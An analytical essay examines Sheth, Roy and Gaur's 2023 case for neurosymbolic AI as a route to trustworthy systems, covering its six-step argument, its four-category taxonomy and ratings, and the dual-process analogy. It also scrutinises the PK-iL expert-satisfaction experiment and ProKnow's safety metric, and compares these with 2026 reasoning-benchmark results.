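# "Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence (Why, What, and How)" by Sheth, Roy and Gaur, and its case for trustworthy AI

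## What the article argues, step by step

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which recognise patterns in data, with explicit symbolic knowledge such as rules, logic or stores of linked facts. Wang, Yang and Wu (2022), in *Towards Data-and Knowledge-Driven AI*, trace its roots to 1943 and its start as a formal field to the 1990s. Interest fell in the 2010s, when neural networks alone were succeeding at many tasks, and revived as researchers ran into the limits of those networks.

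In *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence (Why, What, and How)*, Sheth, Roy and Gaur (2023) argue briefly for combining neural networks with symbolic AI. Their article was the first in the Neurosymbolic AI department of the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* (volume 38, issue 3, pages 56–62), so they had to introduce the field to newcomers as well as argue for it. Amit Sheth was the founding director of the AI Institute at the University of South Carolina, where Kaushik Roy was a doctoral student. Manas Gaur, an assistant professor at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, had written his dissertation on adding explicit knowledge to machine learning.

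Sheth, Roy and Gaur were writing in the spring of 2023, when OpenAI had just released GPT-4 and there were calls to hold back any further rollout of generative AI. In their closing paragraph, they attribute those calls to concern about safety and agree that systems of the day could do significant harm without more guardrails. They propose using symbolic knowledge to build those guardrails.

### Neural networks, symbolic AI and knowledge graphs

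A neural network is a large set of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections in small steps that reduce the network's errors. After training on enough labeled handwritten digits, a network will recognize a new handwritten 7. What it has learned is stored as a great many numbers, with no statement of what makes a 7. Wang and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of the method, because people find it hard to correct or trust a decision when they cannot see the reasons for it.

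Symbolic AI works with statements that a person can read. Silver and Mitchell (2023), in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, give the example of the fact that Ottawa is the capital of Canada and the rule that a capital is located in its country. A program can derive from these that Ottawa is in Canada, and anyone who doubts the answer can look up the fact and the rule. But people have to write the rules, which is laborious, and the rules work poorly on smudged digits and ambiguous sentences.

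A knowledge graph stores facts as links between items. One link might record that warfarin, a blood thinner, interacts with ibuprofen, and another that Nurofen contains ibuprofen. A program that follows both links can warn a patient on warfarin against taking Nurofen and show the two links as its reason. Sheth and colleagues prefer knowledge graphs to formal logic because people can update them easily and they scale to millions or billions of items.

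### The argument in six steps

Sheth and colleagues do not number their reasoning, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. Intelligent behaviour needs both perception and cognition. Perception turns raw data into symbols such as words, digits and colours. Cognition connects those symbols to background knowledge, which makes analogy, reasoning and long-term planning possible.
2. Neural networks suit perception, because they can process enormous volumes of raw data. Symbolic structures suit cognition, because they hold background knowledge explicitly.
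3. Explicit symbols preserve the path from what a system perceived to the knowledge it applied.
4. People can audit that path. A record of inputs, intermediate steps and outputs, known as an audit trail, lets them check how the system reached a decision.
5. Developers can encode guidelines, policies and regulations in the same symbolic form, and so constrain the system as well as explain it.
6. A system that combines the two therefore deserves more trust, above all in healthcare, criminal justice and autonomous driving, where mistakes hurt people.

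Steps 1 and 2 are claims about ability, and steps 3 to 6 are about trust. The article makes nearly the same distinction between "algorithm-level" considerations (abstraction, analogy, planning) and "application-level" ones (explainability, safety). The distinction matters because a system might reason very well without leaving a readable record, or reason poorly and document every step.

In steps 3 and 4, Sheth, Roy and Gaur want to replace post-hoc explanations, which account for an output after it has been produced, for instance by highlighting the words that influenced a model most. They grant that such explanations help developers find faults. But a doctor or patient gets little from them, because highlighted words don't explain the output in medical terms, as "The patient's answers meet this condition of the guideline" would. Similarly, for safety, they want background knowledge to set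 limits during training instead of being added as a patch afterwards.

Several steps in this argument are weaker than the list suggests. Step 3 assumes that the neural part attaches the right symbol to its input. If it misreads "ibuprofen" on a prescription as "paracetamol", the drug checker will reach the wrong conclusion and its record will show no error. Step 5 is a statement of belief, which Sheth, Roy and Gaur introduce with "We believe". Step 6 does not follow for every combination of networks and symbols, even by their own account, since they rate only one of their four categories of such systems high on explainability to users.

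### The analogy with the mind

Sheth and colleagues support the first two steps with a comparison to human psychology. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the labels System 1, for fast, automatic thinking, and System 2, for slow, deliberate thinking. Sheth and colleagues compare neural networks to System 1, which they treat as turning raw sensation into symbols, and symbolic structures to System 2, which they treat as reasoning over those symbols with background knowledge.

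Kahneman divided cognition differently from Sheth and colleagues. *Maps of Bounded Rationality* (Kahneman, 2003), the revised text of his Nobel lecture, includes a diagram of three cognitive systems that separates perception from System 1 and places intuition between perception and reasoning. He wrote that intuition is as quick and effortless as perception, but that it also deals with stored concepts and language can trigger it. His examples include a chess master who walks past a game and announces mate in three, and an experienced nurse who notices subtle signs of impending heart failure. Both judgements are automatic but rely on years of accumulated knowledge, which Sheth and colleagues assign to System 2.

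Intuitive mistakes can also occur without any misperception. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is five cents, but ten cents springs to mind, and 47 of 93 Princeton students got the question wrong even though none of them had misperceived anything.

Kahneman's own remarks still give the article's reading some support. Harvard Gazette's *Nobel Prize winner discusses judgment and intuition* (2008) reports a talk in which he put perception in System 1, along with intuition and emotion. Wang and colleagues quote him as saying at a 2020 AI conference that System 2 "does involve certain manipulation of symbols", which fits the article well, though he also said there that "system 1 certainly knows language", which is harder to fit with it.

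Some psychologists would drop the two systems. In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) object to sorting mental processes into two types according to whether they are conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable. They argue that nobody has shown that these features go together, and that there are good reasons to think they do not. For example, a practised typist types on purpose without attending to each key.

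In *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology*, Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues (2018) reply that current theorists have already given up the bundles and that a two-process theory needs only one defining difference. Two members of that group, Evans and Stanovich, had proposed a candidate in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). They describe Type 1 processes as rapid and autonomous, yielding default responses, whereas Type 2 processes support hypothetical thinking and rely heavily on working memory. Melnikoff and Bargh answer that a defining feature predicts nothing if it correlates with nothing else, and they quote passages in which their opponents slip back into the old bundles.

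The narrow definition, which separates autonomous responses from hypothetical thinking, holds up better than the long list of features, and Güss and Powell (2026) still count dual-process theory among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology. But the narrow definition gives Sheth and colleagues little support, because it does not separate perception from knowledge or imply that a machine should use neural networks for autonomous responses and symbols for hypothetical thinking.

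The trust claims do not need the analogy with human thought. The drug checker can print the two links behind its warning however many systems of thought people have. Sheth, Roy and Gaur still use the human comparison in this half of the argument, writing that people can explain their own cognitive functions and that this "seems to require" a retained mapping from perceptions to knowledge.

The comparison may weaken the trust claims. Silver and Mitchell, who also favour combining neural networks and symbols, think that symbols explain and constrain human thought but are not its foundation. Part of their evidence comes from brain imaging, which shows very similar neural activity for a concept whether a person sees the English word, the Portuguese word or a picture. This suggests that the brain works mostly on the concept and not on the symbol. They also cite Kahneman's point that the reasons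 people give for an action are often not what caused it. An auditor needs a record of the symbolic steps that produced the decision, so human self-explanation is a poor model.

### Knowledge from data alone

Sheth and colleagues acknowledge an alternative to step 2, which is that a system such as GPT-4 can perhaps acquire the necessary knowledge structures from data alone. On this hypothesis, a network that learns to predict the next word across a huge quantity of internet text develops a "cognitive model" of the world, so nobody has to supply a knowledge graph. They don't reject the hypothesis, but they say that such models are black boxes and that this opacity hinders any reliable evaluation of their cognitive abilities.

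That answer works much better for trust than for ability. Researchers can test whether a model can plan by giving it new planning problems and counting how many it solves, without looking inside it. That count is far less useful for learning why the model chose one plan over another, or whether it will choose a terrible one in situations the test didn't cover.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark has since tested abilities close to the functions listed in step 1. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, in which a model has to explore, infer the goal, work out the rules and plan its moves. People can solve all of the games. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

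ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% when its hidden reasoning was also preserved between requests. It also reports that, with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with preserved reasoning and 70.3% without, and that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard setup with 81.2%.

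Results in mathematics support the same conclusion. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. Faisal also mentions OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow under an outside force, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

So the ability half of the argument is weaker but still stands, because the models turned out to make symbols of their own. Astra's notes on the games contain a private shorthand ("extend8 to3; retract10 to2" is part of one plan), and when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code, it wrote a separate solver for each kind of obstacle. The competition system in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, works similarly. Its language model writes and tests small programs, and saves confirmed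 rules and rejected guesses to files. The system scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found Astra's use of symbols "extraordinarily vindicating" after nearly a decade of campaigning for symbolic world models. That seems partly fair, since explicit symbols do appear to help with hard reasoning. But the narrower idea that a designer must supply the symbolic part, because a network cannot come up with one, has become less plausible.

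Symbolic systems without a neural network remain transparent but fairly weak. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a purely symbolic solver that costs a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle and whose reasoning a person can read in full. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation. Combined with a neural system, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which is an improvement but still far below Frieder's score.

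The 2026 results neither strengthen nor weaken the case for inspectability. Astra did best in the setup whose reasoning outsiders cannot read; ARC Prize calls the preserved state "opaque". The benefit probably came from memory rather than secrecy. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had already found that an earlier model struggled partly because the test software discarded its reasoning between moves. Still, an auditor cannot check a memory that the developer keeps hidden. The visible notes are more useful, but they need not contain everything that decided a move, and the jump from 62.7% to 99.9% suggests that they leave out a good deal. Marcus, though satisfied, complains that little is known about how Astra works and that it appears harder to monitor than earlier systems.

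Mathematical proofs don't have this problem. Competent readers can check a finished proof line by line, however obscure the process that found it, because the proof is already the kind of symbolic record that step 4 requires. A diagnosis, a recommendation to a judge or an automated decision to brake a car doesn't come with the reasons for it. A doctor who knows that a model has solved every game in ARC-AGI-3 still has no way to see why it recommended a particular drug.

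## Placing a system in the article's four categories

Whether a neurosymbolic system could show that doctor its reasons depends on which part of the system does the reasoning. Sheth and colleagues sort systems by two questions. The first is which way the knowledge travels. In lowering, the system compresses symbolic knowledge into numbers, and a neural network reasons with them. In lifting, the network turns its input into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons over them.

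A system that uses lowering belongs in category 1(a) if its knowledge started out as a knowledge graph, and in 1(b) if it started out as formal logic. A system that uses lifting belongs in 2(a), the federated pipeline, if its neural and symbolic parts are separate programs that pass each other messages, and in 2(b), the end-to-end differentiable pipeline, if they learn together.

Suppose a patient writes, "I'm on warfarin. Can I take Nurofen for a headache?" The system has two facts from the drug checker, that Nurofen contains ibuprofen and that ibuprofen interacts with warfarin. All four kinds of system could correctly answer no, but they handle the two facts differently.

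### Lowering: the facts become numbers

A graph embedding gives every item and relation in a knowledge graph a list of numbers. One early method, TransE, adjusts the numbers until the list for "Nurofen" plus the list for "contains" is close to the list for "ibuprofen". If Nurofen is (1, 2) and "contains" is (3, −1), ibuprofen should be near (4, 1). A language model also represents words as lists of numbers, so it can take these lists directly as input.

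Embedding drug interactions with TransE loses some of their meaning. Interactions run in both directions, so TransE needs both warfarin + r = ibuprofen and ibuprofen + r = warfarin, where r is "interacts with". Both equations hold only if r is zero and the two drugs have identical numbers, so TransE can only approximate them. Later methods avoid this problem, but Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, still describe embeddings as hard to interpret and note that training only makes a correct link more likely.

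The other technique in category 1(a) changes the model's attention weights. A language model scores how relevant each word is to each other word, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising *e* (about 2.718) to each score and dividing each result by their total. If "Nurofen" and "headache" both score 1 for relevance to "warfarin", each gets a weight of 0.50. If the graph links warfarin to Nurofen and the system adds 1 to the score for "Nurofen", the weights become 0.73 for "Nurofen" and 0.27 for "headache".

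For this category the article cites TDLR, which Rawte, Roy and colleagues (2022) built on the language model BERT. Its developers included Sheth, Roy and Gaur. TDLR draws on two knowledge graphs, ConceptNet for common-sense facts and WordNet for word meanings. It joins their embeddings to those of the words, then applies an attention mask. The mask is cruder than the sum above because it has a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for everything else, so in the drug example the weights would be 0.50 and 0. These no longer add up to 1, which Rawte and colleagues defend by comparing the mask to a prior probability in Bayes' rule.

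TDLR averaged 82.08% on four tasks that require common-sense knowledge. The version of BERT it was built on averaged 76.47%, and a version three times the size averaged 79.25%. The benefit was largest when data were scarce. With 15% of the training examples for SciTail, a set of science exam questions, TDLR scored 90.82%, compared with 85.74% for the BERT it was built on. Over seven tasks from GLUE, a general test of language understanding, its lead over the large BERT was only 0.29 points.

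Rawte and colleagues give two different scores for TDLR on the full SciTail data, 93.55% and 92.89%, and the lower one only ties with the large BERT. They also didn't test the embeddings and the mask separately, so it is unclear which of them helped.

*K-Adapter* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2020), the article's other example, did include a useful control. The researchers left the language model RoBERTa unchanged and attached small networks, called adapters, to it. One adapter learned to name the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence, using Wikipedia text matched to facts in the Wikidata knowledge graph. Another learned grammar. On FIGER, a test of sorting named things into types, RoBERTa scored 77.83 alone, 77.90 with an untrained adapter and 80.54 with both trained adapters. Almost all of the gain therefore came from the knowledge rather than the extra capacity.

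Category 1(b) starts from formal logic, which can state general rules as well as single facts. One such rule is that if a drug interacts with an ingredient, it interacts with every product containing that ingredient. A system can compress logical statements by writing them as tables of ones and zeros, with one table for each kind of relation. One table has a 1 wherever two items interact, and another has a 1 wherever one item contains the other. The tables stack into a three-dimensional block called a tensor.

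Factorisation replaces the block with a short list of numbers for each item and a small table, *R*, for each relation. The product *a*ᵀ*Rb* then estimates whether the relation holds between items *a* and *b*. For 10,000 items and 50 relations, the full tensor has 5 billion cells. With 100 numbers per item and a 100-by-100 table per relation, the compressed version has 1.5 million numbers.

The estimates are approximate, so a true statement may be scored 0.9. If the system combines statements by multiplying their scores, the two facts about Nurofen support the warning to a degree of 0.81, and a chain of ten such facts would support its conclusion to only 0.35. In classical logic, true premises and valid steps lead to a true conclusion however long the chain. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, describe this as a trade-off in which graded truth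 gives up some properties of classical logic but lets a network learn from rules.

### Lifting: the network produces symbols

The article illustrates category 2(a) with LangChain, a library for connecting language models to other programs. In its example, a user's query needs a web search and some mathematics. The language model splits the query, sends each part to the right tool and puts the combined results into words. For the warfarin question, the model would look up Nurofen in a product database, get back "ibuprofen", and send "warfarin, ibuprofen" to an interaction checker. The log would contain both calls and their results.

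The weak point is the translation into symbols. A paper by the computer scientist Henry Kautz in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (Nerode and Liu, 2024) shows this. Kautz gave GPT-4 a puzzle about three houses in which the dog could not live next to the cat, and GPT-4 put the two animals next door to each other. When Kautz let GPT-4 call a logic solver, it translated the clues correctly and got the right answer.

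GPT-4 made mistakes on other puzzles. In one, it left out the unstated condition that no two people share a property. In another, it gave the solver the conclusion as if it were a given fact. With errors like these, the solver works on the wrong problem. Kautz fixed both mistakes with more instructions.

In category 2(b), the training signal passes through every part of the system. A network maps the patient's text to concepts, perhaps giving "takes warfarin" a probability of 0.95 and "asks about ibuprofen" 0.90. If the system treats these as independent, the interaction rule multiplies them and gives the warning a probability of 0.855. When a pharmacist's answer shows the output was wrong, the correction passes back through the rule and adjusts the network. The article's own example is PK-iL, which checks a text against the conditions of a clinical guideline.

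Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, compare several toolkits for building neurosymbolic systems. In their running example, a network learns to read handwritten digits from pairs labelled only with their sum. This saves a lot of labelling, but the network can get the sum right while misreading the digits, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. One toolkit, DomiKnowS, also lets developers supply labels for each concept.

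### The ratings and the reasons for them

Sheth and colleagues rate each category on six qualities. "Domain constraints" is how well developers can hold a system to the rules of a field, and "continual adaptation" is how well the system keeps up with change.

| Category | Perception | Cognition | User explainability | Domain constraints | Scalability | Continual adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
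| 1(a) Compressed knowledge graph | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |
| 1(b) Compressed formal logic | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 2(a) Federated pipeline | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| 2(b) End-to-end differentiable pipeline | High | High | High | High | High | High |

Category 1(a) gets its high ratings because networks can process enormous graphs and people can update graphs easily. Compression blurs the relations between items, so cognition is rated medium, and explainability is rated low because users cannot trace how the system used the compressed knowledge. A medium rating for domain constraints seems fair, since a mask can steer a model towards approved links but does not forbid a bad answer. Category 1(b) uses formal logic, which lacks the graphs' advantages in scale and ease of updating, so it rates poorly on nearly everything.

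Sheth and colleagues rate the federated pipeline medium on three criteria because everything depends on how well the language model understands the query and the field. They rate its scalability high because models and plug-ins are widely available, and its adaptation low because language models are expensive to retrain. They rate 2(b) high throughout because its parts learn together, so an improvement in one can benefit the rest.

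The article describes no scoring procedure or benchmark for its ratings, so they are best read as the informed opinion of three researchers whose own method is in the top-rated category. Researchers still have no agreed way to measure these qualities. Chiatti and colleagues place systems on four scales of their own, but say these need formal definitions and metrics before they can be a practical tool.

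The high rating for scalability in 2(b) looks the most doubtful. According to Sinha and colleagues, DeepProbLog, one of the best-known toolkits of this kind, searches exhaustively because the logic language it is built on does. Scallop is faster partly because it can keep only the most promising results. Sinha and colleagues also report a steep learning curve and a shortage of user-friendly tools. A hospital might well find it harder to add a new kind of rule than the table suggests.

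### Lowering loses the audit trail

The argument for trust supports the four categories very unequally. It depends on a record where someone can find "warfarin interacts with ibuprofen" and see that the system used it. After lowering, that fact remains only as a small influence on many numbers. TDLR's mask keeps even less of the fact than an embedding does, because a link recording that two drugs are both sold as tablets would produce the same 1 in the mask as a link recording that they interact dangerously.

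Rawte and colleagues write that embeddings blend the different contexts of a word and lose specific meanings, which is why they added the mask. Their results give a reason to expect better accuracy from lowering, especially with little data, but not to expect an explanation that a patient could follow. Lifting keeps the fact readable when the system uses it, so the case for trust applies mainly to 2(a) and 2(b).

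A developer can recover some of this by keeping the original graph and checking the network's answers against it. Chiatti and colleagues describe one such check, in which a program deletes predicted links that break the graph's rules. The check can catch a wrong answer, but it won't show how the network arrived at it.

### Systems that fit badly

Kautz earlier proposed a six-type classification, which *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Acharya, Raza and colleagues, 2023) summarises. It orders systems by how closely they integrate neural and symbolic methods and does not rate them on explainability. Kautz's third type, in which a network passes its output to a symbolic reasoner, corresponds to lifting. The fourth and fifth types, which build rules or logical statements into a network, correspond to lowering.

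Kautz's second type, symbolic problem solvers that call on a neural network for suggestions, has no obvious place in the article's scheme. The Go program AlphaGo is an example. AlphaProof, a later relative that writes mathematical proofs, shows why the omission matters for trust. Chiatti and colleagues point out that AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposed a particular intermediate step, but the proof-checking program Lean guarantees that the finished proof is correct.

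Many chatbots are also hard to place because they look up facts and paste them into the model's prompt. The facts stay readable, as in lifting, but the network does the reasoning, as in lowering. Acharya and colleagues report another scheme, by Yu and colleagues, that helps by separating systems in which the network makes the final decision from those in which it only narrows the search that a symbolic reasoner carries out. If the network makes the decision, the log shows which facts about ibuprofen the chatbot retrieved, but not whether they affected its answer.

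### The federated pipeline and the agents of 2026

Yu's scheme also has a class for systems that alternate between neural and symbolic steps, which describes current tool-using agents better than a pipeline does. In 2023, a typical system split up a query, called its tools and reported back. A current agent uses each result to choose its next step, and may write a new tool. Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* that most combinations of language models and logical solvers still fixed the choice of solver in advance.

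The medium rating for cognition is out of date. It was based on the language model's limited understanding of the query, and GPT-4 did need Kautz to state what was implicit in a logic puzzle. Given GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, high would now be the natural rating.

The low rating for continual adaptation was questionable from the start. When researchers discover a new drug interaction, a pharmacist can add it to the database and the next query will use it, with no retraining. A graph-embedding system, which the article rates high, has to recompute at least some of its embeddings. K-Adapter can add a new body of knowledge without disturbing the old, but correcting a single fact inside an adapter still requires more training. For the drug question, at least, the two ratings seem reversed.

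Domain constraints have probably improved too. The article was referring to rules written into the prompt, which the model might misunderstand. Developers can now enforce many rules outside the model, for example with a program that blocks any answer about medicines until the interaction checker has run. Scalability has become more complicated. Chiatti and colleagues warn that choosing the right tool gets less reliable as tools grow in number and variety.

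I would expect explainability to have risen along with ability, but the case for moving it above medium is weak.

An auditor can read the tool calls but not the model's reasons for making them, and Chiatti and colleagues note that one early misreading can spread through all the later steps. *Current Practices for Building LLM-Powered Reasoning Tools Are Ad Hoc* (2025) objects to sequential designs on similar grounds, because the computation must pass through a language model that cannot guarantee correct reasoning. When an agent writes its own solver, the auditor has to check the solver too, since no expert has vetted it.

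The log can also be misleading because it records only the calls the agent made. If the agent does not recognise Nurofen as a medicine that needs checking, it will not call the interaction checker, and every entry in the log will still be correct. An auditor therefore has to know which calls the agent should have made.

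## Checking the experiment behind the 70% and 47% figures

Sheth and colleagues support their high ratings for category 2(b), the end-to-end differentiable pipeline, with one experiment. In the preprint, the caption to a diagram of a mental health assistant reports that expert satisfaction reached 70% with such a pipeline, compared with 47% for language models in federated pipelines, such as OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The main text calls the improvement "drastic". A clinic choosing between the two designs could reasonably take this as a reason to prefer the one whose parts are trained together.

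The experiment doesn't support that choice. The 47% figure is for a different kind of system, and the federated pipeline in the same study had the highest accuracy.

### Tracing the figures

The caption cites *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Suicidality Assessment on Social Media* (Roy, Gaur and colleagues, April 2022) as its source. That paper introduced PK-iL, the method in the diagram, but it reports no satisfaction scores. It also could not have included tests of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released seven months later. The nearest number in it is a score of about 0.7 for agreement among three expert annotators. That score doesn't measure satisfaction, because annotators can also agree that an explanation is useless.

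Both figures appear in a later paper by Roy, Zi and colleagues (2023), *Process Knowledge-infused Learning for Clinician-friendly Explanations*. The team posted it on 16 June 2023, about six weeks after the article's preprint. Sheth, Roy and Gaur are among its seven authors, so they probably had the results already and cited the older paper because the new one wasn't out. The wrong citation is a small slip, but the caption also describes the results incorrectly.

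### How PK-iL chooses a label

PK-iL (Process Knowledge-infused Learning) predicts a label for a text by checking the text against each condition of a guideline. The guidelines in the 2023 study were the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which the team wrote as six conditions, and the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire with nine conditions.

A language model turns the text and the wording of each condition into lists of numbers, and a formula scores how similar the lists are. The program counts a condition as met if the score reaches a threshold. It learns a separate threshold for each condition from expert-labelled examples. Fixed rules then assign a label based on which conditions are met.

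Suppose a sleep clinic's guideline has two conditions, "has trouble sleeping" and "feels tired during the day". Patients who meet both are labeled "refer", those who meet only the first are labeled "monitor", and everyone else is labeled "no action". One patient's message scores 0.62 for trouble sleeping and 0.48 for tiredness. With both thresholds at 0.50, the message meets only the first condition, so the program chooses "monitor", but an expert who read the message chose "refer". A second message scores 0.70 and 0.44, and the expert chose "monitor".

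Training searches for thresholds that reproduce the expert's labels. Any tiredness threshold above 0.44 and up to 0.48 labels both messages correctly. If training sets the threshold at 0.46, the program will label the first message "refer" because the patient meets both conditions, and it can report that reason.

That reason has an advantage over highlighted words, because the conditions did determine the label. But the explanation ends with the conditions, and nobody can tell from the lists of numbers why the message scored 0.48 for tiredness.

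The team's rules also simplify the guidelines, sometimes badly. Meeting one condition is enough for the depression label, so a post about poor appetite would get it. Clinicians who use the PHQ-9 add up points for all nine problems, and each problem adds at most 3 points towards the usual cut-off of 10.

For suicide risk, the two most serious labels require all of the first five conditions. The fourth describes some intent without a specific plan, and the fifth describes a specific plan. The original scale treats these as degrees of severity. A post can easily resemble both descriptions because they share most of their words, but a clinician reading an explanation that lists both as met would read that the person both has and lacks a specific plan.

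### Whether the pipeline is "fully differentiable"

Sheth and colleagues describe the pipeline in the diagram as "fully differentiable from end to end". In a differentiable system, a small change to any adjustable number causes a small change in the error, which the training program can calculate and use to decide which way to move the number. A hard threshold doesn't work this way. In the sleep example, lowering the tiredness threshold from 0.50 to 0.49 changes neither label, but lowering it to 0.48 flips the first one. A developer could replace the jump with a smooth curve, but the formulas in both PK-iL papers keep the jump.

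Roy and colleagues set the thresholds in two ways. One was Newton's method, which relies on slopes. The other was a grid search, which needs no slopes. It tries values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and keeps those with the smallest error. Trying every combination of six thresholds would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ trials, so the team presumably tuned them one or a few at a time.

More seriously, the parts didn't learn together. The team first fine-tuned the language models, then tuned six thresholds for suicide risk or nine for depression on top of the finished embeddings. A wrong label could move a threshold but could not correct the language model that had misjudged the text. PK-iL is a lifting method because it turns text into readable conditions and applies rules to them, but it looks closer to 2(a) than to 2(b) by the article's own distinction.

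The diagram also includes a text generator that converses with a patient under constraints from the guideline. PK-iL has no such generator. According to the main text, the experiment improved satisfaction with "the system's responses", but the experts saw explanations of labels on Reddit posts.

### What the experts compared

The team started with 448 posts from forums about suicide. An untuned version of the method, with every threshold at 0.5, proposed a label for each post. Three experts reviewed the labels, corrected 235 of them (52%), and recorded which conditions justified each correction. Those 235 posts became the suicide-risk dataset for the experiment. The high correction rate shows how much the method depends on tuning.

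Roy and colleagues then showed explanations to the experts who had helped build this dataset and asked how often they found them beneficial. The experts answered 70% for PK-iL and 47% for the baselines, which were ordinary language models the team had fine-tuned to predict the label directly. The paper illustrates the baseline explanations with highlighted words. It also shows an explanation from text-davinci-003 that the team considered useful to clinicians, but reports no expert rating for that model.

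The caption attributes the 47% to the wrong kind of system. The study compared guideline-based explanations with post-hoc explanations and has no satisfaction score for a federated pipeline.

The comparison the experiment did make is also seriously flawed, because the team told the experts that humans had written the PK-iL explanations and that language models had written the others. Roy and colleagues describe this as a way to control for bias. They may have worried that clinicians would mark down anything written by a machine, but if so, the instruction protected only PK-iL. To control for this bias fairly, the team could have described both sets in the same way or not mentioned where they came from.

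The choice of raters may also have helped PK-iL, because the experts had attached guideline conditions to these posts themselves and then judged the explanations in the same terms. The paper doesn't give the number of explanations they rated, so readers can't tell how precise the result is. With 50 independent ratings of each kind of explanation, the true gap could plausibly range from about 4 to 42 points, compared with about 17 to 29 points with 500.

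I still think the result modestly supports another of the article's claims, that post-hoc explanations are of little use to doctors. But the 23-point gap combines any real benefit with whatever the false description added.

Roy and colleagues also examined the 30% of PK-iL explanations that the experts did not find beneficial, and found that the models had trouble distinguishing casual mentions from serious ones. If the program takes a figure of speech literally, it will wrongly mark a condition as met, then correctly derive a label from it. The explanation will be easy to follow but wrong, like the drug checker's record when the checker misreads a prescription.

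### Accuracy, and the federated pipeline that won

The accuracy results are better evidence for PK-iL. In the 2023 study, PK-iL improved on the baselines by up to 14% on the suicide-risk data and up to 23% on PRIMATE, a set of posts about depression.

The 2022 paper by Roy and colleagues has a full table of results for six language models. The version of PK-iL with the more elaborate similarity formula raised accuracy by between 4 and 17 percentage points, with an average gain of 10.7. AUC-ROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, rose by an average of 6.3 points, though RoBERTa's did not improve. Neither paper gives the size of a separate test set, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new posts. Still, accuracy rose for all six models and the method adds very few adjustable numbers, so checking a text against the guideline does seem to help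 these models.

It seems to help text-davinci-003 as well. For that model, Roy and colleagues used LangChain, the library that illustrates category 2(a) in the article. They asked the model about each condition in turn, then applied the guideline's rules to its answers. This federated pipeline had the highest accuracy of any system on both datasets.

So the experiment gives no reason to rate 2(b) above 2(a), and its accuracy results favor 2(a). text-davinci-003 was much larger than the other models, which probably explains a good deal of its lead. But a clinic would still care that the federated version chose more accurate labels and could list the same guideline conditions as its reasons. To find out which explanations clinicians prefer, the team would have had to show them both lists without revealing which system produced each one.

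### ProKnow and "89% safer" questions

The same group made a more ambitious safety claim in another project. *ProKnow* (Roy, Gaur and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that generates follow-up questions for people who may have depression or anxiety, and reports that its questions were 89% safer than those from language models without the method. This result is directly relevant to the article's claim that developers can write guidelines in symbolic form and use them to constrain a system.

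ProKnow chooses the next question by adding four scores. The first is the probability that the language model gives the question. The second rewards the right order, such as asking whether a patient feels anxious, then how often, then about causes. The third measures the question's similarity to a medical knowledge base. The fourth compares the question with a "safety lexicon", a list of words and phrases that clinicians associate with depression or anxiety, such as "panic attacks" and "hopelessness".

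The team measured safety with the same lexicon, a list of approved terms. The metric, the average number of unsafe matches, counts a term in a question as unsafe if it matches nothing on that list.

The metric sometimes gives a sensible result. A model that didn't use the method suggested "Did you check your dopamine?", a strange question to ask a patient, and the metric penalised it because "dopamine" is not on the list. But a clinician might well ask "Is anyone with you today?", which names no symptom, and a cruel question about a patient's hopelessness would get credit for including the word "hopelessness".

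The 89% comes from the scores of four models with and without the method:

| Model | Unlisted terms, without ProKnow | With ProKnow | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transformer | 2.2 | 0.306 | 86.1% |
| Fine-tuned T5 | 2.0 | 0.171 | 91.5% |
| QG-LSTM | 1.167 | 0.106 | 90.9% |
| QG-Transformer | 1.32 | 0.133 | 89.9% |

The average score across the four models drops from 1.67 to 0.18, a fall of 89.3%, which matches the reported figure. This means the questions contained 89% fewer unlisted terms. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that using the metric to judge harm would require expert validation.

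The team also ran an ablation, a test that adds the parts of a method one at a time to see which ones matter. The fine-tuned T5 model's safety score stayed at 2.5 when they added the order score and the knowledge base, then fell to 0.2 when they added the lexicon. QG-LSTM stayed at 1.6 and QG-Transformer at 1.32 until the lexicon was added, when they fell to 0.1 and 0.133. Two of the models have higher starting scores here than in the main comparison, and the paper doesn't explain why.

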